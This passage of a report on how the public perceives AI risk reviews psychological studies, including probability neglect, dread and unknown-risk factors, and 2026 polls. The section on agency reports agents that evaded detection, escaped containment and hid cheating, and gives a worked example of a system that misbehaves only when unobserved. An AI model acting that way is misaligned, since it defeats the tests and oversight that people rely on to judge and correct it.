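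Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about high risks lowered the rating of benefits by about one point, and reading about low risks raised it by 0.74. Reading about large benefits lowered the rating of risk by 0.62. But people who read that a technology had few benefits did not rate it as riskier, possibly because they knew that useless technologies are seldom dangerous.

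The experiments show that information about risk changes beliefs about benefit, but neither team showed that feelings cause the change. The affect heuristic is a good explanation, but there are others. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". A reader might also infer that an industry with few accidents is competently run and therefore probably useful.

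Feelings often summarise experience well. A person who once fell ill after eating a wild mushroom has good reason to feel disgust at the next one. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that such feelings make decisions faster and more accurate, and that people who lose them through brain damage decide badly. Feelings mislead when they come from something irrelevant, such as an advertisement or a dislike of a company's founder. AI was not among the technologies in these experiments.

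### Probability neglect

The best-known demonstration of how fear can make people disregard the odds is *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Some participants imagined an experiment that might give them a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and others imagined that they might lose $20. The researchers told some people in each group that the chance was 1 percent and others that it was 99 percent, then asked how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The table gives the median answers.

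| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People facing the loss of money would pay 18 times as much to avoid the larger chance as to avoid the smaller one, while people facing the shock would pay less than 50% more.

Fear may not explain the whole difference. Participants could multiply $20 by 1 percent, but a shock has no market price, and each participant saw only one probability. Some may have named a modest sum because they had no way to calculate an amount.

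Another experiment from the same article did not replicate. Forty participants chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they had only a 1 percent chance of getting what they chose, 70 percent preferred the kiss, compared with 35 percent when they were certain to get it. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47 percent preferring the kiss at a 1 percent chance and 51 percent when it was certain. They did not repeat the shock experiment, and the page on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no attempt by anyone else to do so.

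In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) describes a test he ran with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. They stated the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, which was 1 in 1,000,000 for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. Half the students in each group also read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful".

With the plain description, the average payment was $71 for the smaller risk and $194 for the larger one, an increase of 173 percent. With the gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241, or 81 percent. Sunstein had predicted a smaller percentage increase with the gruesome description, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The students also had to choose from a list of sums that ended at "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could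 not have reported a payment ten times as large for the larger one.

Even the students who read the plain description were willing to pay less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk. People have trouble with small probabilities whether or not they are frightened, and few of us have any experience that would teach us the difference between one small probability and another. In a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, people offered about the same amount for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000.

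Other studies do suggest that emotion adds to the problem. Researchers compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to make people angry, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. People felt more threatened by the waste even when the risk was the same. The effect was almost as large as that of a 4,000-fold difference in risk, and it remained large after the researchers explained the numbers with comparisons to everyday risks.

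Probability can also affect what people do without affecting how they feel. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, the odds affected how much people would pay for risky investments but hardly affected how worried they said they were. A survey of how worried people are may therefore miss a belief about probability that still guides their choices.

Ignoring the odds can be sensible when nobody knows them. A walker who meets a bear does not need to estimate the chance of an attack before backing away. Sunstein accepts that people who cannot assign a probability might be right to focus on the worst case. This matters for AI because informed people disagree widely about the probabilities. The experiments, however, dealt with shocks, cancer and radiation, not AI.

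### Vivid cases and the spread of concern

Availability makes a harm seem more likely when people can easily recall examples of it. People who neglect probability, by contrast, may know the right figure and ignore it. The two effects are hard to tell apart in practice. In one study, people offered more for flight insurance against terrorism than for flight insurance against all causes, even though the second policy also covered terrorism. The word "terrorism" may have made an attack seem more likely, or it may have stopped people from thinking about likelihood at all.

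The effect of a vivid event fades. Many more people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake, but the proportion who buy it then steadily declines. Attempts to reassure people can also backfire. Sunstein cites evidence that people become more concerned about a small risk after discussing it, even if they mostly hear that harm is very unlikely. When the economist Kip Viscusi gave people conflicting information from government and industry, they put more weight on the more alarming account, whichever source it came from.

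People hear about most disasters from others. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, describe how concern can grow or shrink as news spreads. After an accident, scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends each pass on part of what they have heard and add their own interpretation. People respond by avoiding a product, protesting or demanding new rules. Those responses have their own costs and can affect other industries.

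Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. It may also have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering.

Kasperson and colleagues do not treat all of this as exaggeration, because an accident that kills nobody can still show that a company or its regulator is less competent than people had assumed. A count of deaths leaves that out. They also describe pressure on the experts. During a 1984 public scare about chemicals in food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two sources of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded petrol was another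 significant source. Kasperson and colleagues' framework does not yet predict which accidents will cause alarm. High concern after heavy coverage therefore does not by itself show that the public has overreacted.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 let researchers study how dread affects behaviour. Many Americans stopped flying, including some who admitted that the risk was tiny but didn't want to spend a flight feeling afraid. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of them drove instead, which is more dangerous per mile. In 2004 he estimated that this had caused about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, and in 2006 he estimated about 1,500 for the twelve months after the attacks.

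These estimates depend on how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, which nobody can observe. In 2009 Jenny Su and colleagues found no unusual increase in driving across the country, but fatal crashes had risen in the Northeast, and they suggested instead that stress had made people there drive worse. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 by comparing regions. They found that road deaths had risen most where driving had risen most, which was where people had more cars and more miles of highway. Closeness to New York mattered less. This supports the idea that people drove to avoid flying, though stress may also have contributed to the deaths.

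People who avoided flying that autumn may have judged the danger in the air reasonably, since nobody knew whether more attacks were coming. If they made a mistake, it was overlooking the danger of driving instead.

Web searches offer some evidence of what draws public attention to AI risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked at how often people searched for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation". Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent researchers and executives signed a public warning about extinction in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Specific deaths apparently caught the public's interest more than a general warning had. But a search shows only that someone is curious, not that they overestimate how common the harm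 is.

### Why people may worry too little

The American psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and used the term "psychic numbing" for the loss of feeling that let some of them work among the dead. Psychologists now also use it for distant observers' weak response to very large numbers of deaths. Nobody can feel a million times as much about a million deaths as about the death of one person whose story they have heard.

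In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People probably imagined one oil-soaked bird and chose an amount based on how that made them feel. Proportions can matter more than totals. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found in 1997 that saving 4,500 lives seemed more worthwhile in a refugee camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000.

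Numbing is sometimes useful, because a rescue worker who felt every death in full could not keep working. It becomes a problem when someone has to compare disasters of different sizes. If it applies to AI, people will be only slightly more worried about a system that could kill a billion people than about one that could kill a million. The evidence so far comes from studies of other harms, such as those to birds and refugees.

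People also underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that it grows from 4 to 8 in the third year. Someone who expects it to keep growing by 4 a year will predict 36 by the tenth year, when the true figure is 1,024. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated this bias in 1975, and later experiments found it even in highly educated people who knew about it. Assuming constant increases is usually accurate enough over short periods, and most exponential growth eventually slows.

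Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias makes the public dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress, such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. A reader may understand compound growth and still doubt that AI will improve that fast. To distinguish the bias from such doubt, a researcher could give people a growth rate, ask where it leads after ten years, and separately ask whether they believe the rate.

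The same authors suggest that people avoid warnings about extinction because they don't want to think about death. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that people defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs. In a 1989 experiment, American judges set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Those who had just answered questions about their own death set it at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. According to the theory, they were defending their moral beliefs. But when 21 laboratories later tried to repeat another of the theory's central experiments, in a project called *Many Labs 4*, they found almost no effect.

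Not dwelling on death is reasonable when people can do nothing about it, but it does harm when it stops them from reducing a risk. To see which warnings about AI might move people to act, Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

This result may mean that people turned away from the thought of death, but they may also think that extinction is unlikely or that they can do nothing about it. Polls cited in the paper find that around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is hard to explain if most people refuse to think about the subject. The paper also discusses *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that helped to rouse the American public. If reminders of death made people reject a warning, that film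 should have failed. The paper's explanation is that many viewers remembered the Second World War or had seen pictures of Hiroshima. But this explanation depends on whether people have seen anything similar before, and no longer on avoidance of death.

People have no memories of a danger without precedent to draw on. Trippenbach and colleagues point to research showing that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and argue that stories of an AI takeover are too remote for people to do this. However, the research was not about AI, and people can remember a warning without believing it. Doubting a disaster that has never happened is usually sensible, since most imagined disasters never happen. This rule fails for a technology that is changing quickly, because the past record covers only earlier and weaker versions of it. Fiction can substitute for experience,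 but a film about killer robots might make a takeover easier to imagine or make it seem like something that only happens in films.

Daily use can lower concern as well. When researchers told people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 1 in 4 million, 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Sunstein explains that they treated such a small chance as zero. Over 50,000 trips, about two a day for 68 years, the same risk adds up to roughly 1 in 80.

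Safe experience is real but limited evidence about risk. If something goes wrong on a fraction *p* of occasions, the chance of *n* trouble-free occasions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*. So a person who has used a chatbot 1,000 times without serious harm can be fairly confident that such harm occurs in fewer than about 3 uses in 1,000. But this is little evidence about an accident that happens once in a million uses, and even less about more capable systems that nobody has used yet. Familiarity also doesn't always reduce fear, as the lasting dread of nuclear power shows.

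People may also play down a risk because they profit from it. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the other reviews. The industry may have sought out researchers who already agreed with it, so these figures don't prove that money changed anyone's mind.

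Experiments can settle that point by assigning interests at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had students play the two sides in a lawsuit over a road accident. All the students read the same documents and guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Those playing the injured person guessed higher than those playing the defendant. The gap was much smaller when students learned their roles only after reading, so their interest probably affected how they read the evidence.

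An employee who owns shares in an AI company could have the same bias, and so could a researcher whose funding depends on AI being dangerous. Insiders may also know more than other people, so having something to gain is not enough reason to dismiss their views. These studies concern tobacco and a lawsuit, and they do not measure the size of the effect among people who work on AI.

### What each mechanism predicts for surveys about AI

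If these mechanisms affect opinions about AI, they should leave different traces in people's answers.

| Mechanism | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Affect heuristic | People who read only about AI's benefits also lower their ratings of its risks |
| Probability neglect | Worry about a vivid disaster barely changes when the stated probability does |
| Availability | Estimates of one kind of harm rise after a memorable case and later fall back |
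| Social amplification | Concern follows the amount of coverage more closely than the severity of the event |
| Numbing | People worry about as much over a million deaths as over a billion |
| Underestimating growth | People who accept a growth rate still predict too little change from it |
| Avoidance of death | People play down extinction but not harms that kill nobody |
| Lack of precedent | People play down any harm that has never happened, deadly or not |
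| Familiarity | People worry less after they start using AI, even about harms their use tells them nothing about |
| Financial or professional interest | Estimates shift when people join or leave an AI company |

Some of these results would also appear if people were reasoning well. An incident that reveals something new about AI ought to raise estimates. Availability would be a better explanation if estimates rose just as much after a widely covered incident that revealed nothing new, or fell when coverage faded and nothing else had changed. Regular users of AI and employees of AI companies may be calm because calm people are more willing to use AI or take those jobs, so researchers need to question the same people before and after they start.

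People who expect AI to become very powerful have reason to expect both great benefits and great dangers, while people who think it is overrated have reason to expect little of either. If most people reasoned this way, those who saw more benefit in AI would also see more risk. A negative correlation between ratings of risk and benefit would fit the affect heuristic better. But it could also arise because people disagree about how well developers will control AI, since good control would make it both safer and more useful.

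People may play down the risk of extinction because they avoid thinking about death or because extinction has no precedent. Both explanations predict low concern, so a survey about extinction cannot separate them. A survey could separate them by asking about nuclear war, which is deadly but has a precedent in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and about AI taking over nearly all paid work, which has no precedent but need not kill anyone. The first explanation predicts that people will play down nuclear war, and the second that they will play down the loss of work.

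To detect probability neglect, researchers have to ask people about worry and probability separately, then ask how worried they would be if the probability were much lower. Someone like Ruth, who gives disasters extra weight, should report much less worry, while someone like Maria, who goes by feeling, should report about the same amount as before.

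## Which features of AI set off dread and the sense of the unknown

The dread and unknown-risk factors combine separate beliefs about a hazard, such as that nobody can control it or that science doesn't understand it. People can be right about some of these beliefs and wrong about others. To judge whether a high score for AI is reasonable, a researcher has to ask which features people think AI has and which of them it really has.

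### Where AI falls beside other hazards

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards in April 2025. The dread score combined five scales: control over the risk, the number of people exposed, how terrifying the risk is, how fatal its consequences are, and how voluntarily people take it on. The unknown-risk score combined four: how delayed the risk's effects are, how new it is, how well workers know it, and how well experts know it. Respondents also rated each hazard's overall risk. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

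| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and card details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware (harmful software) | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing (fraudulent emails) | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

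Carbone and colleagues describe generative AI as high on both dread and unknown risk. Its unknown-risk score is far above those of the other items on the list, but its dread score is only the fourth highest and barely above the average of 4.35. Respondents also thought it less risky than every other item except browsing the internet.

Respondents who dreaded AI more tended to rate it as riskier. The correlation was 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards, so dread accounted for about 22 percent of the variance in individual ratings of AI's risk. This is close to the 20 percent Sjöberg gives for individual answers in general. People also found AI unfamiliar, but their unknown-risk scores had almost no correlation with how risky they thought it was (−0.05).

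Technical experience did not make AI seem familiar. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by how similarly they answered. In the group with the highest self-rated expertise, 29 of the 37 members worked in IT. This group rated phishing 1.98 for unknown risk and AI 4.07. The boundaries between the groups were blurred, but AI had the highest unknown-risk score in all four.

The questionnaire defined generative AI as software that produces text, images and videos, and its examples included ChatGPT and Gemini. In April 2025 such systems could write working programs and solve difficult mathematics problems, but they were unreliable at long tasks without supervision. Respondents were rating a tool they might use at work, in a survey about online threats, so their answers are weak evidence of how much they would dread AI weapons or a system that escaped human control.

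### Nine features, and whether AI has them

The table below lists nine features that researchers have linked to dread or to the sense of the unknown. Carbone and colleagues published combined scores instead of the answers on each scale, so the middle column shows only which score a feature belongs to. Their questionnaire left out three of the nine.

| Feature | Ratings of generative AI in Italy | Does AI have the feature? |
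|---|---|---|
| Lack of control | Part of the dread score (4.39) | Yes, for some systems that act on their own |
| Catastrophic potential | Part of the dread score, but only as the number exposed | Possible, but no such catastrophe has happened |
| Involuntary exposure | Part of the dread score | Depends on the use |
| Unequal distribution | No rating | Yes, in some uses |
| Risk to future generations | No rating | Mainly if a catastrophe is permanent |
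| Newness | Part of the unknown-risk score (4.50) | Yes, for recent systems |
| Delay | Part of the unknown-risk score | Yes, for some harms |
| Difficulty of observation | No rating | Yes, in important respects |
| Lack of scientific knowledge | Part of the unknown-risk score | Yes, in important respects |

Much of the evidence for the last column comes from two international reviews. One is the second International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts and published on 3 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The other is the preliminary report of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, released on 1 July 2026. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the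 two reviews are not fully independent.

The original control scale concerned only control by the people exposed to a hazard, but when people call AI uncontrollable, they may mean that even its developers cannot control it. Bengio said in September 2026 that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had acted against instructions and escaped containment (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The International AI Safety Report also treats loss of control as a continuing risk, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology news site heise. So people are right to think that developers can lose control of some systems, but the incidents Bengio described do not show that the loss could become permanent, as it does in AI takeover scenarios.

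The evidence on catastrophic potential is less direct, because no AI accident has yet killed large numbers of people at once. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't an estimate of probability, and people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or at 50 percent could all agree with it. The Italian ratings don't show whether people believe AI could be catastrophic either. On the closest scale, participants rated whether few or many people are exposed, so a harmless service with a billion users would score high.

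Whether AI threatens future generations depends largely on the same evidence. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control would affect everyone who might have lived later, while most frauds harm only people alive today. A person who fears a permanent catastrophe may therefore rate AI high on both features because of that one belief. Treating the ratings as separate reasons for concern would count the belief twice.

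People can usually choose whether to use a chatbot, but not whether a court, an employer or a criminal uses AI on them. Livingston's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Aversion in Public Policy*, gives the example of PATTERN, a system that helped US officials identify prisoners eligible for parole. PATTERN made the work much faster, but it overestimated how likely prisoners from minorities were to reoffend. Officials gained most of the convenience, while its errors harmed prisoners who had not chosen the system.

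The effects on employment may be unequal as well. According to heise, early evidence suggests that total employment may not fall, but demand for entry-level workers in creative professions is declining. An average across all workers would not show a loss that falls mainly on people starting their careers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats who is most vulnerable as a separate question from which risks are most severe.

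Newness is easier to establish. Researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s, but ChatGPT was less than three years old when the Italian workers filled in their questionnaires. Nuclear power became more familiar over several decades while reactors kept doing much the same job. AI may not become familiar in the same way, because someone used to a chatbot may next meet an agent that can spend money or write software unsupervised. According to a digital policy project's summary, CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the International AI Safety Report leaves open whether progress up to 2030 will slow down, level off or speed up.

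Some harms from AI are immediate, such as losing money to a fraudster who uses a cloned voice. Others may take years to appear. heise describes initial findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking, which users might not notice until they had to work without the tools. Anyone who gives "AI" a single rating on a scale from immediate to delayed has to average these cases.

Observability matters because people cannot respond to a danger they do not notice. CADE reports that tests before release do not always predict how a system will behave in the world, and that developers often keep important information to themselves. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains raw data from an experiment that could show whether the visibility of a risk affects fear. In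 April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read about either visible or invisible AI risks, attributed to one of six sources, such as scientists, governments or AI itself. The survey measured their fear of AI and their trust in it.

People are also right that scientists do not fully understand AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research priorities that include assessing loss-of-control risk and developing methods to verify that a system works as specified. When Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents said that scientists understood the risks of X-rays well, engineers had much better methods for calculating the dose from an X-ray than researchers now have for assessing the risks of AI. But ignorance allows a wide range of reasonable estimates of the danger, including low ones, so it does not show that the danger is large.

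The Italian workers' answers fit this evidence fairly well. AI stood out most in their ratings of unknown risk, and its newness and the gaps in scientific knowledge about it are well established. Their dread was moderate, and the features behind dread depend much more on which system a person has in mind. A high unknown-risk score for AI is therefore poor evidence of bias. Dreading every use of AI equally would be harder to justify.

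### Whether two factors are enough

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, tested the two-factor map on a much longer list of hazards. Their Basel Risk Norms contain ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and AI. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, and another of 2,360 rated them on the nine classic scales. Each person rated only part of the list, so each item received about 150 ratings of overall risk and about 47 on each of the other scales.

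The researchers finished collecting the data on 10 October 2022, a few weeks before the launch of ChatGPT. Language models could already write fluent paragraphs, and other programs could make pictures from a description, but few members of the public had talked with a capable chatbot. Most respondents probably based their ratings of AI on news, films and products such as voice assistants.

Hussain and colleagues analysed the nine scales with principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Two components accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation, but most of that came from the first, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. This supports the 1978 result less strongly than the 80 percent figure suggests. The first component included dread and fatal consequences, as expected. But newness and lack of knowledge among those exposed,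 which were expected to belong to the unknown-risk factor, correlated with the first component at least as strongly as with the second.

This seems to conflict with the Italian survey, where unknown risk clearly set AI apart. The choice of hazards may explain the difference. The Basel list ranged from things people considered very safe to things they considered very dangerous, so one broad dimension of danger could account for much of the variation. The Italian list contained only digital hazards, most of which had been familiar for years, so the most obvious difference between AI and the others was that AI was new.

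The Basel data also suggest that the nine scales miss something that helps predict perceived risk. Together, the scales explained 81.8 percent of its variance across the items. The figure rose to 91.0 percent when Hussain and colleagues added data from a separate project in which people wrote down the first words that came to mind in response to thousands of cue words. Further analysis suggested that part of the improvement came from feelings about the words and from how common or familiar they were. These results apply to the list as a whole, and the article does not discuss what drove the ratings of AI in particular.

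For Livingston's dissertation, 417 American adults rated how dangerous AI would be in 22 government uses, including weather forecasting, patent decisions and air traffic control, between July and September 2023. At the time, OpenAI's most capable public model, GPT-4, could pass many professional exams but often made things up and could rarely finish a long task alone. In a factor analysis of the ratings, one factor accounted for 53 percent of the variance, so people who thought AI dangerous in one use tended to think it dangerous in others.

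Nevertheless, neither a single factor nor two factors fit the answers well enough to meet the usual statistical standards. The second factor improved the fit, but Livingston kept the single-factor model. The analysis does not directly test whether dread and unknown risk are separate, because respondents rated only danger. It also compared people, while the Basel analysis compared hazards. People can differ in their general attitude to AI and still agree that some uses are much more dangerous than others.

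*Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society* (Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, 2024) classifies AI by its perceived social risk and social value. The classic map does not include value, although people who see AI as useful may accept risks they would otherwise reject.

### Fear of AI in human jobs

Unlike most hazards in earlier studies, AI can do work that people associate with human judgment. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024), in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, propose that people fear AI in a job when it seems to lack the human qualities the job needs.

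The survey covered 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries, and six occupations: doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each occupation should be. On the same scale, they rated how far AI could have each quality "at its full potential" and how afraid they were of AI doing each job. A one-minute video had introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars, the voice assistant Siri and online advertisements, so the answers do not concern any particular recent model.

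For each person and job, the researchers counted how many of the eight qualities AI could supply. Suppose a woman thinks a judge needs 90 for fairness and 40 for warmth, and that AI could reach 60 for fairness and 50 for warmth. Only AI's warmth meets her requirement, so these two qualities add one match to her total. The theory predicts that people with more matches will be less afraid.

Each additional match went with only a slight fall in fear, about one point out of 100, and the number of matches explained 0.4 percent of the variance in individual fear. When the researchers averaged the answers for each job in each country, matches explained 40 percent of the variance. Averaging had removed most of the differences between individuals, as in the older studies that Sjöberg criticised. The figure fell to about 15 percent once the analysis allowed for some jobs causing more fear than others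 everywhere. The mismatch may help explain why a country fears AI judges more than AI journalists, but it explains very little of why one person is more afraid than another.

Average fear varied widely between countries. It was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. In those last three countries, matches and fear were not related in the expected direction. Dong and colleagues caution that a few exceptions among 20 countries could arise by chance. They also found no significant correlations between fear and national measures such as income, religiosity and investment in AI for any of the jobs.

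In a study of 20 countries, AI judges caused the most or second-most fear in every country, and more than the theory predicted. One possible reason is that a defendant cannot choose the judge, has little control over the verdict and may lose years of freedom. These features belong to the classic dread factor and would remain even if AI were perfectly fair and intelligent. The study did not measure them, so this explanation still needs testing.

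Fear of a mismatch can be reasonable. Researchers can compare an AI judge's decisions with those of human judges to study whether it would treat defendants fairly, which is a factual question. Whether a care worker should feel warmth, or only behave kindly, is partly a question of values. Most participants had never seen AI do these jobs, so their ratings of its potential were predictions, and better evidence about its performance should change them.

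### Agency and intention

The classic scales came from research on hazards such as pesticides and reactors, which have no goals, so none of them measures whether a hazard could act on purpose. Johnson and Tversky's participants saw homicide, war and terrorism as similar, which suggested that this might matter, since all three usually involve someone who intends to kill.

To judge risk, it is often enough to know whether an AI system behaves differently when someone tries to check or stop it. This doesn't require settling whether AI can have intentions in the human sense, which philosophers dispute. A faulty valve leaks just as much when an inspector is watching, but Bengio told the Security Council that some AI agents had tried to evade detection and had altered their answers to hide cheating.

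Behaviour of this kind weakens the evidence from safety tests. Suppose a system misbehaves half the time when it believes nobody is checking, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, it will misbehave in only 5 percent of them, but it will misbehave 50 percent of the time in ordinary use if it believes nobody checks it there. Running more tests of the same kind will make the 5 percent estimate more precise without revealing the higher rate. The possibility that AI might conceal its behaviour is therefore a relevant reason to worry more about it.

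People can also see agency where there is little or none. A chatbot that writes "I want to help" may seem to have wishes because a human who wrote those words would have them. This impression could increase fear if people imagine a hidden enemy, or reduce it if they imagine a friend. Either way, it would be a poor guide to risk unless the system's behaviour supported it.

Dong and colleagues theorize that human qualities in AI reassure people whenever a job requires them. If perceived agency causes fear, some of the same qualities could alarm people, since a determined machine would be harder to stop than an indifferent one. The 20-country data offer weak evidence of this. When the analysis included the job's requirements, AI's potential and the number of matches together, people who credited AI with more potential were slightly more afraid. But people who rated the requirements higher were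 also more afraid, so some participants may simply have tended to choose high numbers.

A direct test would add scales for agency to the usual questionnaire, such as whether a hazard could act against the wishes of the people using it or hide what it was doing. Participants would rate AI alongside reactors, pesticides, terrorism and fraud. If the new ratings closely followed those for lack of control, agency would be part of the dread factor. If they grouped AI with terrorism and fraud regardless of how people rated control, agency would be a good candidate for a further factor. Neither the Basel nor the Italian questionnaire included such scales.

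### One word for many hazards

The word "AI" itself affects how people feel. Livingston randomly assigned 834 Americans one of three terms, "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "advanced technology", and asked them to write down the first three words or phrases that came to mind. The most common responses to "artificial intelligence" were "robot" and "scary". For "algorithm", the most common was "math", followed by "don't know".

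They then rated their feelings about each response from 1 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive). The average was 3.16 for artificial intelligence, 3.43 for algorithms and 3.54 for advanced technology, so even feelings about artificial intelligence were slightly positive on average. The difference between "artificial intelligence" and "algorithms" could come from the affect heuristic, because officials could use either name for many of the same systems. But respondents may have taken "artificial intelligence" to mean a more powerful system that acts with less supervision, and it would be reasonable to feel differently about such a system.

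People distinguish between uses of AI when asked about them separately. In Livingston's survey, respondents rated every government use that drew more opposition than support as more dangerous than average. They also rated traffic management as more dangerous than average, but more of them supported AI in that role than opposed it. The University of Zurich likewise reports that people clearly distinguish abstract scenarios in which AI threatens humanity from specific present-day problems.

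A single position on the map can hide such differences. Suppose people rate their dread of a spelling checker at 1 out of 7 and of an autonomous weapon at 7. If a survey asks only about "AI", and half the respondents picture the spelling checker and half the weapon, the average is 4, which fits neither. The average could also be 4 if everyone pictured a chatbot and felt moderately uneasy. Generative AI had the widest spread of overall risk ratings among the seven hazards in the Italian survey, even though everyone had read the same definition. Some respondents may have disagreed about the danger of the same tool, while others may have been thinking of different uses.

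## What surveys of the public show

By late 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI worried them. For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults nationwide: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent said they were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all.

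Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This is consistent with the Quinnipiac result, because a person can worry about autonomous AI and still worry more about criminals and governments.

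Chapman University in California surveys Americans every year about their fears. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported the latest results on 20 October, from data collected in the spring. Corrupt officials ranked first and another world war second. AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Fears about AI had not reached the top ten before. AI replacing people at work was also in the top 25.

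In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of randomly chosen people. He left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3 percent did.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
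|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect AI to do more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | 9% chose the positive answer |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | More negative than positive answers |
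| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which helps explain why so few of their respondents were positive. In Pew's survey, 37 percent chose it. Among Democrats, 56 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 49 percent of Republicans.

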